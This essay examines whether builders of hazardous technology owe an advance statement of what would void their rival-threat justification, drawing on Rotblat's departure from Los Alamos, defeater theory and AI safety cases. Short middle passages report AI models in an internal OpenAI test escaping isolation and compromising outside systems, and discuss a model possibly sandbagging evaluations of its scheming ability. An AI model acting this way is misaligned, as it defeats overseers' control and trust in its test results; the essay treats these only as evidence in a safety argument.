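# Conditional justifications for hazardous research and the duty to state in advance what would void them

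## Joseph Rotblat and the reason that lapsed

A conditional justification for hazardous research is a reason for doing dangerous work that would otherwise be wrong, and it holds only while some outside condition, usually a threat, persists. Scientists, companies and governments have built weapons on the ground that a rival might build them first, a reason that lapses if the rival's threat goes away. Do people who rely on such a reason owe others a statement of what would show that it has failed, before the evidence is in? Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, never made one, and his case shows how hard it can be to say afterwards when the reason lapsed.

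### Why he joined and how he left

Rotblat first told the story publicly in 1985, in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called "Leaving the Bomb Project", and retold it in interviews over the next twenty years. In Poland in February 1939, his experiments on uranium fission suggested to him that a chain reaction could release enough energy for an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, from 1998, he said he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, but he kept thinking that German physicists might have fewer scruples. He showed his calculations to his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no errors and declined to advise him on the moral question. Germany then took only weeks to overrun Poland. "My scruples were finally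 overcome," he wrote in the essay, in a passage reproduced in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*.

Rotblat did not want anyone to use the bomb, but he argued that if Hitler had one, the Allies could stop him from using it only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He began experiments at Liverpool late in 1939 with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and in January 1944 he reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project was designing the weapon. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb.

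That March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was "to subdue the Soviets". The Soviet Union was then an ally, losing thousands of soldiers a day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, and the version in his 2002 paper for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation differs slightly. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds the remark plausible, if a little too perfect as a story, and reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thought it not implausible.

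Rotblat stayed until December, then left because of news about Germany. Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project. Chadwick passed this on to Rotblat, who later said in e-mails that it decided him. A contributor to The New York Review of Books, who had received the e-mails, described them in 2005. Rotblat also recalled asking to leave within a few days of hearing the news.

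When Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there had a thick dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute the dates in it, and the officer conceded that it was worthless. The officer still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

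Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had stopped trying to build the bomb. He sailed more than four months before Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, although some accounts, including obituaries, put his departure after the surrender.

Rotblat may also have been pushed to leave. Brown argues, in Wellerstein's summary, that Groves and the British were quarrelling over French scientists on the project, and that Chadwick had an interest in simplifying matters by removing everyone who was not British from his delegation. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. He warned in his essay that he had left out personal elements that were not unimportant. The essay is therefore weak evidence that conscience alone made him leave Los Alamos, but much better evidence of why he believed he was there.

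### Two defeaters and two dates

Rotblat gave more than one account of when that reason failed. In the 1998 interview he said he saw as soon as he reached Los Alamos that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. The Americans were making an enormous effort, with their industry untouched by the war, and were still a long way from a weapon. Germany was losing and could hardly build one with fewer resources. Given why he had come, he said, his presence "was not really justified" from the beginning. But he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily, until he heard that they had abandoned the project.

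Either of two facts could have voided Rotblat's reason. Germany was unlikely to get the bomb, which was a reason to leave early in 1944, and it had given up the attempt, which was a reason to leave that December. Between those dates, he spent most of a year working on the gamma rays that accompany fission.

It isn't obvious which date was right. Suppose a physicist in early 1944 puts the chance of a German bomb at one in fifty. If he thinks even that chance of Hitler alone having the bomb is intolerable, he stays until it is close to zero. If he thinks only a probable threat can justify such grave work, he leaves immediately. Both standards rest on "the German danger", but they lead to departures ten months apart, and Rotblat had not chosen between them in advance.

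His later accounts shift, as one would expect from that. The 1985 essay runs together the slowness of the American effort, the likelihood that the European war would end before the bomb was ready, and finally Germany's abandonment of its own bomb project. According to the archive's summary of GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* (1986), made for an American television history, his reason vanished once he saw that the bomb would come too late for the war in Europe. That concerns the Allies' timetable more than Germany's. In 1989 he told Sherwin that his motivation was gradually "becoming invalid". None of this need be dishonest, since a man who never settled the condition can sincerely remember it in several ways.

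In *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996), a review of a history of the hydrogen bomb for Times Higher Education, Rotblat wrote that the German project had for all practical purposes folded by 1942, before the Manhattan Project started in earnest, though the Allies did not know it. If his justification depended on there actually being a German project, it had failed before he arrived in New Mexico, but if it depended on the evidence he had, it could hold until someone gave him better evidence.

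That gives some power to whoever holds the evidence. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves accepted the Alsos findings at the end of November or the beginning of December 1944, and that he tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working. Norris was unsure how far it spread anyway. If Norris is right about the attempt, the person most committed to finishing the bomb was also controlling the information that could have released others from building it.

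In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the refugee physicists Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a bomb was feasible and that it was quite conceivable Germany was developing one. They also warned that this would be hard to find out, since a plant for separating uranium isotopes need not be large enough to attract attention. Anyone who will stop building a bomb only on proof that the rival has no project may therefore never get that proof, and so may never stop.

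### Those who stayed

Rotblat was puzzled that so many scientists whose main motive had been Germany carried on after the German threat ended, though he had not expected Groves to wind up the project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some scientists had come to think the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that they were a minority, while most were content to let others decide.

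Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when his colleague Bob Wilson asked him to join the bomb work. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman said that he refused and went back to his thesis for about three minutes, then began to pace, thinking that Hitler's Germany might build the bomb first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was calculating. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young army technicians who had been punching numbers into IBM machines without knowing what the numbers were for. He got permission to tell them, and they did nine problems in the next three months, up from three in the previous nine months.

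Feynman attributed what came next to that kind of absorption. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the printed transcript of a 1981 BBC interview, Feynman (1998) said that he had started because of the German danger, and that when Germany's defeat removed it, "not the singlest thought" came to him that he now had to reconsider. He called this immoral. In the 1975 talk he was gentler, saying that people start for a good reason, come to enjoy the work, and then "you stop thinking". While the others celebrated the first test explosion, he found Wilson, who he said was the only one still thinking about it at that moment, moping over the terrible thing they had made.

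Rotblat was watching his reason for the work and could not tell quite when it had gone, whereas Feynman did not notice that his had ended when Germany surrendered. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) remarks on how few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Feynman blamed himself for not reconsidering, which is a narrower charge than having been wrong to continue. Had he reconsidered, he might have concluded, as some of his colleagues did, that the war with Japan was a new reason to continue. His justification would then have changed without anyone having to announce it.

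### A reason that never depended on Germany

The official case for the bomb had always differed from Rotblat's. In 1941 the British government's MAUD Committee, set up the year before to study whether a uranium weapon was possible, reported that it was. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft reached Washington that July. The committee estimated that a bomb with about 25 lb of active material would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Even if the war ended before then, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote, "the effort would not be wasted", since no nation would want to be caught without so decisive a weapon.

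The report treats Germany as a reason to hurry. The committee knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, and it thought its own line of work would occur to any capable physicist. But it never made Germany's defeat a condition for stopping, and Groves took the same view four years later. In a memorandum that Byers quotes, he recorded a conversation of 27 March 1945 in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that defeating Germany would "remove the race element from the picture" without removing the need to go ahead. Rotblat was working under a condition that the people directing the work had not accepted, and he learned this only from a chance remark at dinner.

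The MAUD Committee did name one exception, saying the effort would be wasted in the event of complete disarmament, which it called unlikely. The committee was judging whether the work would be useful rather than whether it was right. Still, the sentence has the form of a stated condition, written down years before any bomb existed. It would have constrained nobody, because it depended on an event the committee did not expect to happen.

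### The terms, and three duties

In this report, the *builder* is whoever does the hazardous work, whether a state, a company, a team or a single scientist. The *rival* is the party that the builder fears will have the technology, and that fear is the builder's reason for building it. A *conditional justification* is a reason for doing something otherwise wrong that applies only while some fact is true, here that the rival is a threat. A *defeater* is a fact or piece of evidence that would void a justification. It need not concern the rival's progress. Rotblat later decided that deterrence could not have worked on Hitler, because he was convinced that Hitler would have ordered an atomic attack on London from his bunker whatever the retaliation. That conclusion undermines the original argument even without any news from Germany. The *threshold* is the level of evidence or probability at which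 a named defeater counts as met. Rotblat's two dates differ largely because they reflect different thresholds. An *advance statement* is a statement, made before the evidence is in, of which defeaters the builder accepts.

A builder with a conditional justification might have any of three duties. The duty to stop means ending the work once the justification fails, whether or not anyone said beforehand what would void it. The duty to review means continuing to check whether the justification still holds. The duty to state means saying in advance what would void it.

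A person can meet one of the three duties and break another. Feynman, by his own account, broke the duty to review, and whether he also broke the duty to stop depends on whether the war with Japan gave him a good enough reason to go on. Rotblat kept reviewing and did stop, though whether he stopped on time depends on which defeater one applies. A builder could also publish an admirable list of conditions and then ignore it when they came about.

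Hardly anyone would deny that researchers should stop hazardous work when their only reason for it has gone. The duty to review that reason follows closely, since nobody can act on a failure they have not noticed. The duty in question is the duty to state in advance what would void the reason. Rotblat left without having made such a statement, so a conscientious person can evidently manage without one. To make one, he would have had to decide, before he had an experiment running at Los Alamos, whether his reason would lapse when Germany was unlikely to build a bomb or only when it had abandoned its project. It is less clear whether anyone was entitled to ask him to decide that, or whether the statement was his to make when the bomb belonged to two governments.

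## The premises of a rival-threat justification and what would defeat each

A builder who justifies the work by pointing to a rival's threat relies on five premises, only one of which is about how close the rival is to succeeding. Strong enough evidence against any one of the five voids the justification.

| Premise | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The rival is likely to get the technology. | The rival has abandoned its project, or lacks the money, materials or skill to finish it. |
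| The rival's having it would be far worse than its not having it. | A less dangerous government has taken over, or the technology turns out much weaker than people feared. |
| The builder's having it too would remove much of that harm. | Retaliation would not deter the rival, or owning the technology gives no protection against it. |
| The builder's own work is less dangerous than what it prevents. | Accidents, leaks or theft prove likelier than expected, or the work is helping the rival along. |
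| No safer means would do. | A treaty, inspections or a purely defensive project would achieve about as much. |

The news that led Rotblat to leave the Manhattan Project bears on the first premise, and his later conviction that the threat of retaliation would not have deterred Hitler bears on the third.

The evidence that would count against the third premise depends on how building is meant to help. If the builder hopes to deter the rival, evidence that the rival would accept retaliation counts against the premise. If a laboratory makes a dangerous virus to design a vaccine, the relevant evidence is that the rival will use a different strain. A company that wants to build first so that it can set the rules gains little if a competitor catches up within months.

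Evidence against the fourth premise usually comes from the builder's own facilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. An incident like that raises the estimated danger of the work but isn't evidence about any rival's progress. The same document describes a possible safer means, which OpenAI calls pacing the frontier, in which leading laboratories would act together while governments changed incentives and helped to monitor them. OpenAI had not yet published concrete proposals for it, so at that stage it was something to investigate rather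 than a defeater.

Moderate confidence in each premise leaves much less confidence that all of them are true. A builder who is 90% sure of each of the five, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure of them all. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% in the conclusion. They cautioned that this calculation holds for independent claims that must all be true. The premises about a rival aren't independent, and some make others less likely. For example, a rival weak enough to deter easily is also less likely to get the technology.

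### Evidence against the conclusion and evidence against the support

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock divides defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but leaves open whether it is true. In his example of an undercutting defeater, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom you trust, says that Herbert is incompetent. You no longer have a reason to believe what Herbert told you, but you also have no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

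Intelligence reports fail in both ways. Suppose a builder's main evidence is an agent's report that the rival is enriching uranium at a plant in a certain valley. If inspectors find a fertiliser factory there, they have rebutted the report. If the intelligence service learns that the agent had never been near the valley and had sold the same story to three governments, it has undercut the report, but the enrichment plant may still exist.

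The two discoveries should move the builder's estimate by different amounts. Say the builder put the rival's chance of getting the technology at 15% before the report and 50% after it. Undercutting the report removes only what it added, so the estimate should fall back to about 15%. The inspectors' visit could push it lower. Whether 15% is low enough to void the justification depends on the threshold, which the builder can work out from the other premises.

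An advance statement that mentions only proof that the rival has stopped would therefore leave out the class of defeaters that discredit the evidence for the threat. These are probably easier to find, because discovering that a source lied takes less work than searching a country for a hidden plant.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If someone reliable reports that Simon has a grudge against Herbert, the original argument about the swans holds again. Similarly, a builder told that the valley is empty can fairly ask whether the inspectors saw the right valley. But a builder who wants to go on has a strong incentive to keep asking such questions, and much less incentive to ask whether the agent was ever there.

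A rival-threat justification can weaken as its evidence ages, even without new information about the rival. Pollock argues that people have to presume that what was true a little while ago is still true, because nobody can observe everything at once. He calls this defeasible presumption temporal projection. A two-year-old report of a weapons programme supports the claim that there is a programme today only with the help of that presumption, which gets weaker as the report ages.

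*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) holds that when two equally reliable sources disagree, as when one friend says that it is raining and another that it's a fine day, the right response is to believe neither. What to do is a separate matter. A doctor whose evidence is evenly split between two diseases may do best to treat neither, if the wrong treatment would be worse than none, while someone torn between two picnic sites can pick either. Likewise, a builder with two conflicting reports about a rival's programme should have no firm belief about it, but still has to decide whether to build by comparing the harms of building and not building.

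### A necessary condition for building

Four of the five premises fit into one line:

p × r × L > h

The chance that the rival gets the technology is p, and the harm if it does is L. Building would remove a share r of that harm, but the builder's own work carries an expected harm h, which includes any harm from speeding up the rival. If the builder does nothing, the expected harm is p × L. If it builds, the expected harm is p × (1 − r) × L from the rival plus h from its own work. Building lowers the expected harm only if the second total is smaller than the first, that is, if p × r × L > h.

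Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold for p, which is h ÷ (r × L). Suppose L is 100, r is 0.4 and h is 8. The threshold is then 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. A builder with these estimates can't justify the work if the rival's chance of success is one in five or less.

The justification can fail even if the threat from the rival stays the same. With p at 0.5, well above the threshold, the harm prevented is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, and the harm caused by the work, h, is 8. If the builder learns that its work would remove only a tenth of the harm, r is 0.1 and the harm prevented drops to 5, which voids the justification. If r stays at 0.4 but a series of accidents raises h to 25, the justification is also void, since 20 is less than 25.

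The threshold rises to 0.8 in the first case and to 0.625 in the second. A builder that had announced only that it would stop when p fell below 0.2 could continue at 0.5 and truthfully say that its stopping condition had not been met.

It is easy to leave speeding up the rival out of h, because it happens in another laboratory. Suppose the builder's work raises the rival's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, either by proving that the project is possible or by leaking. Building removes only 40% of the harm from a successful rival, so the higher chance adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units of expected harm. That would leave 2 of the 8 units in the example for all accidents, theft and misuse on the builder's own side.

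The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. Pollock's 1994 paper describes a lottery ticket that costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion. Anyone who believed that the ticket would lose would throw it away, and that would be a mistake. Likewise, the physicist who put the chance of a German bomb at one in fifty couldn't dismiss that chance just because it was small. With r at 0.4 and h at 8, though, L would have to be more than 1,000 to justify staying, ten times the figure above.

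The inequality compares building only with doing nothing, so it omits the fifth premise, that no safer means would do. With the original estimates and p at 0.5, building prevents 20 units of expected harm and causes 8, a net gain of 12. If an inspection treaty would remove only 30% of the rival's expected harm instead of 40%, but would cause only 1 unit itself, it would prevent 15 units for a net gain of 14. Building comfortably passes the test, but the builder should still choose the treaty, even though it is less effective against the rival.

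### Invented numbers and wrongs that nobody can weigh

Nobody knows these numbers, and a builder who wants to continue can always pick a p above the threshold. People who assess safety cases share this worry. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) uses five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, to rate how strongly the evidence supported each claim. It gives no point estimates because they would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

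The 2025 paper on confidence shows what can go wrong when people do produce figures. It used 50 instances of a small OpenAI language model as simulated experts to estimate the chance that each of eight doubts about a safety case would hold up. For the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut their systems down, the estimate was 67%, and ten repeated runs varied by only about six percentage points. But consistent answers from one model are poor evidence that 67% is right. The method was also better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 past questions, which is more impressive, though those questions had known answers to score against.

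Barrett and colleagues conceded that putting numbers on confidence is hard, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. Putting numbers into the inequality is also hard and worthwhile, though it helps more with sorting disagreements than with deciding whether to build. If two advisers disagree about whether p is 0.4 or 0.9 and the threshold is 0.2, they don't need to settle it, because the work passes either way. If they also disagree about whether h is 8 or 25, they should focus on h, because at 25 the work fails if p is 0.4 and passes if p is 0.9. A builder that has spent its whole intelligence budget on the rival and never had an outsider estimate h may have been studying the wrong quantity.

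Someone may also object that making a weapon whose only use is to kill civilians is wrong, whatever harm it would prevent. The inequality is compatible with that view because satisfying it isn't enough to make the work permissible. But a justification that appeals to harm prevented fails if the inequality isn't satisfied, since by the builder's own estimates the work would do more harm than it prevents.

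A government that believes it may give its own citizens' lives more weight than other people's is a harder case. It could pass the test with its own weights and fail with equal ones, and the question of which weights are right cannot be settled by calculation. But if the government has to write down its estimate of h, others can ask whose deaths the estimate includes.

### How safety engineers list defeaters

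Engineers already do something like this when they argue that a system is safe. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) used Pollock's distinction to build confidence by removing doubts. In their method, now called eliminative argumentation, the engineer writes down a claim, lists the reasons for doubting it, and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or argument. They also distinguished undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself, such as the discovery that an intelligence report was forged.

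Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and trial logs that show no user errors. But the reviewers may have looked at an old version of the design, and the people in the trials may have been unlike the people who will use the device. Goodenough and colleagues treat four of six such doubts as eliminated. They write this as 4|6 and read it as "4 out of 6", but warn that it is neither a fraction nor an ordinary probability. This notation avoids invented probabilities, but it counts a trivial doubt and a fatal one equally. They say they care mainly about the doubts that remain, and a reader of a rival-threat justification would want to see those too.

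BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes a systematic search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) says that a doubt nobody has investigated leaves the claim it targets unsupported, and therefore the main conclusion too, so the case stays incomplete. If investigation sustains the doubt, the engineers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. By that standard, a builder who has never looked into a treaty hasn't shown that no safer means would do.

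Lists of defeaters can get long. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers 171 that an AI system generated for just two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. No builder could name everything that might void its reasons, so an advance statement would have to focus on the most important defeaters.

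Engineers have also been poor at recording the defeaters they find. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that opaque records make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They drew 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers and turned them into a standard form, which records who raised the defeater and why, where it applies, what risk remains, and what should prompt another review. This last entry is the closest this literature comes to an advance statement of what would void a justification, but it commits the engineer only to reviewing the argument, not to stopping work.

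Recent AI safety cases use the same tools. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that the model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed it lacked at least one of them. Barrett's review team found defeaters of both of Pollock's kinds. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth, as a rebutting defeater of the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They also raised an undercutting defeater, which was that DeepMind had not ruled out the model deliberately underperforming on the tests. If it did, its low scores would not be evidence of inability, though it might still be unable.

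DeepMind listed some defeaters for its scheming inability safety case and maintained that the case would hold for the near future, but the reviewers found that it had not explained why the remaining risks were acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that such a case also explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, because AI developers are actively working to give their models many of the abilities that would undermine it.

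In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines would have someone outside the group that wrote the argument write a dissent report looking for holes in it, and would let each senior reviewer veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all the affected training would take effect at once. This plan ties a defeater to an action, which the engineers' forms don't do.

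A list of defeaters is of little use to a decision-maker who wouldn't recognise one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers state that they understand the argument well enough to explain, challenge and revise it, and also state what they don't understand. Others could then challenge that statement. The paper applies the idea to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It also devises tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but does not try them on anyone.

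Safety cases like these mostly cover the danger of the builder's own system, which is only one part of h. They leave out whether the rival is still trying, how bad its success would be, and whether it would help for the builder to have the technology. A laboratory could therefore have an excellent safety case for work it began because of a rival that has since given up.

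## Why a builder might owe a statement in advance

Rotblat kept his conditions for leaving to himself, and nobody at Los Alamos asked him for them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, defines a race by its justification. The builder does something that would otherwise be bad for other people because it improves the builder's chance of beating a rival whose victory would be worse for the world. Saunders argues that anyone who reasons this way should write down the conditions under which they would stop, and have a plan for stopping. Two of his conditions are a lead so big that hurrying is unnecessary, and a change in either party that makes the builder's victory less worth having.

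Saunders offers this mainly as protection against the builder's own mistakes. The blogger lovkush goes further in *When would you leave Anthropic notes*, saying that employees of leading AI companies, especially those who worry about catastrophe, are obliged to tell the public regularly what would make them leave.

The duty to state has three versions of increasing strength, and the arguments for it don't all support the same one. In the weak version, the builder must be able to say, when asked, what would void its justification. In the middle version, it must record those conditions before the evidence is in, somewhere it can't quietly change them. In the strong version, it must publish them.

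### Judging one's own cause

The builder usually decides for itself whether its reason has lapsed, and the longer the work goes on, the more the builder loses by deciding that the reason no longer holds. Suppose a company with 20 staff resolves to stop if the rival's chance of success falls below 20%. Four years later it has 2,000 staff and the estimate is 15%. Somebody will suggest that 20% was always too cautious. That may be true, but a company that wrote down the original figure has to explain why it changed its mind, while one that didn't may not notice the change.

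Saunders thinks that people who have put a lot of time into building something, even into making it safe, can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hypothesizes more broadly that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will sway their judgement, and suggests that anyone joining an AI company publicly commit to red lines first. These are observations rather than data, and it would take experiments to find out whether limits set early restrain anyone later.

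Saunders watched OpenAI face this choice when it drafted its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a system it had rated a critical danger. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine a case where they would want to. They could, but the people who wanted to release the system would also have been judging whether that case had arrived. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made such a commitment, though the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough.

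A builder has a duty to stop once the justification fails, with or without a written statement, so a critic can reply that the statement is unnecessary. The statement doesn't change whether continuing is permissible, but it helps guard against bias in the builder's judgment of that question. For a similar reason, a judge whose brother is on trial must step aside even if she would have reached the right verdict, because nobody, including her, can be sure that she would. A builder could also address this problem by handing the decision to someone with nothing to gain from continuing.

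An early judgement isn't automatically better than a later one, either. A builder knows least at the start, and its judgement is already biased because it wants to begin. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who announced in November 2025 that he was joining the AI company, discussed the risk that it would distort his views. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other opinions. But he declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his new colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

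A builder can state in advance what would void its justification and still revise that statement later, as long as it does so openly, with the date and the reason beside the old text. Readers can then judge whether the builder learned something or just became comfortable with the risk.

This requires only a record and at least one reader who wouldn't mind the work ending. In a LessWrong discussion of Saunders's essay, a member of the site's team favoured close scrutiny by a small trusted group, such as auditors or a non-profit board. Saunders conceded that his call for the broadest possible authority had perhaps been too idealistic. The builder's growing stake in continuing therefore supports the middle version, but is not by itself a reason to publish.

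### What the builder owes the people it endangers

Hazardous work also endangers people who never agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. On this view, nobody can justify a wrong act to others.

It doesn't follow directly that a builder must tell people its reasons. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets calling his theory contractualism, because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about what reasons people have to accept or reject principles. An act could therefore be justifiable to someone who never hears the justification.

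A case for disclosure has to compare two rules. The first lets builders impose a grave risk for as long as they privately judge that a rival is a threat. The second also requires them to say beforehand what would end their permission. This requirement gives people in danger some protection against a builder who is mistaken or lying, while an honest builder has to write a few pages and give up some freedom to improvise. Someone living under the risk could therefore reasonably reject the first rule. The comparison changes if publishing the statement would help the rival, because some of the harm from disclosure would then fall on the people in danger.

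Scanlon's example of a city that has to remove hazardous waste comes close to this. Digging it up will release some chemicals, but leaving it would be worse, so officials may go ahead if they warn people to stay indoors. In a later variant, the officials know that secret removal would injure fewer people, because warnings will attract the reckless. Contractualists still favour the warnings. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that everyone should object to officials hiding important information because they think the public can't handle it.

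However, a person who learns when a weapons project would stop cannot use that knowledge to protect themselves, as a warned resident can by closing the windows. They gain only a basis for objecting, voting or asking questions, and those who live under another government may not gain even that.

The work of the German philosopher Rainer Forst supports a shorter argument for disclosure. He argues that every person has a right to justification, and that this right comes with a duty to provide it. He wants actual procedures for justifying the rules people live under, as well as good private reasoning. He considers it domination when others decide a person's basic standing without any possibility of that person taking part.

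Forst also requires reciprocity, which means that nobody may make demands that they deny to others. If a builder may go ahead because a rival might, then the rival may go ahead because the builder might, so each project can be used to justify the other. A named defeater gives them a condition that both could accept, such as stopping once inspectors confirm that the other side has stopped.

Forst's argument about basic rights covers the members of one legal order, but an engineered virus would cross borders. His general theory is broader and, according to the review of *The Right to Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, requires moral reasons that everyone relevantly affected can share.

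In *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* (2020), Thomas Besch objects that Forst's requirement leads to a vicious regress, and that people can't tell whether they have met the duty to justify. If Besch is right, the duty to state is easier to apply than the duty Forst describes, because a builder can know whether it has said what would void its justification, even though it may never know whether its reasons are good enough for everyone.

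### What nobody can foresee

Health authorities have a similar problem when they decide which treatments to fund, because reasonable people disagree about the principles. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) require authorities to publish the grounds for their decisions, to use reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant, and to revise decisions in light of new evidence and arguments. Daniels and Sabin also require someone to enforce these conditions. The aim is legitimacy, meaning that people who lose by a decision should be able to accept the authority of those who made it. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) distinguishes this from justice.

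Publicity and revisability suit a rival-threat justification well, since builders and the people they endanger will disagree about how bad the rival's success would be. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, an earlier editorial with the same main title, Daniels (2000) wrote that there "must be no secrets where justice is involved", but he did not ask authorities to state their principles in advance. He doubted that anyone could write principles beforehand that would yield fair decisions, and expected the reasons to develop as committees dealt with real cases. This is a serious objection to requiring builders to make their statement in advance.

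Foresight is especially hard with AI. A comment on *Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, a LessWrong post about red lines, points out that clear lines are difficult to draw beforehand because AI progress is uneven and comes from many small improvements.

Daniels's answer depends on decisions being repeated, though. A committee that refuses a drug this year can hear an appeal and approve it next year, and later patients benefit from what it learned. In a project to build a weapon or release a self-spreading organism, the decision that matters may come only once. The builder also has to name only a few facts that would clearly void its reason, rather than a complete set of principles, and it can add to the list later.

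The builder should also revise the list when needed, without waiting for an appeal. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health*, a study of South African court decisions, notes that Daniels and Sabin's framework treats appeals and revision as one condition, so a revision starts only when someone appeals. In the *Mazibuko* case, the court instead treated revising policy as part of the government's own constitutional obligation. The court's approach is better for secret or highly technical work, because outsiders often can't see the evidence they would need for an appeal.

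Publicity can also make decisions worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, explain that even fully rational citizens may reward a bad decision and punish a good one if they lack information. Suppose a president has secret evidence that a rival's programme has ended, while the public sees only the rival's parades. Stopping the president's own programme would be right but would look weak. If the president had also published a condition about visible missile tests, voters might hold the president to it despite the better evidence.

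The danger to others still supports the strong version as the normal requirement, because people can't check reasons they haven't seen. If publishing the statement would put them at greater risk, the builder can give it in full to reviewers who act for them, and tell the public that it exists and who has it.

### Whether silence reveals another motive

Some people who say they are building only because of a rival can't name anything that would show this reason no longer applied. Others may then suspect them of having another motive, such as money or the curiosity that Rotblat found among his colleagues. The weak version of the duty is enough for this test, since somebody only has to ask.

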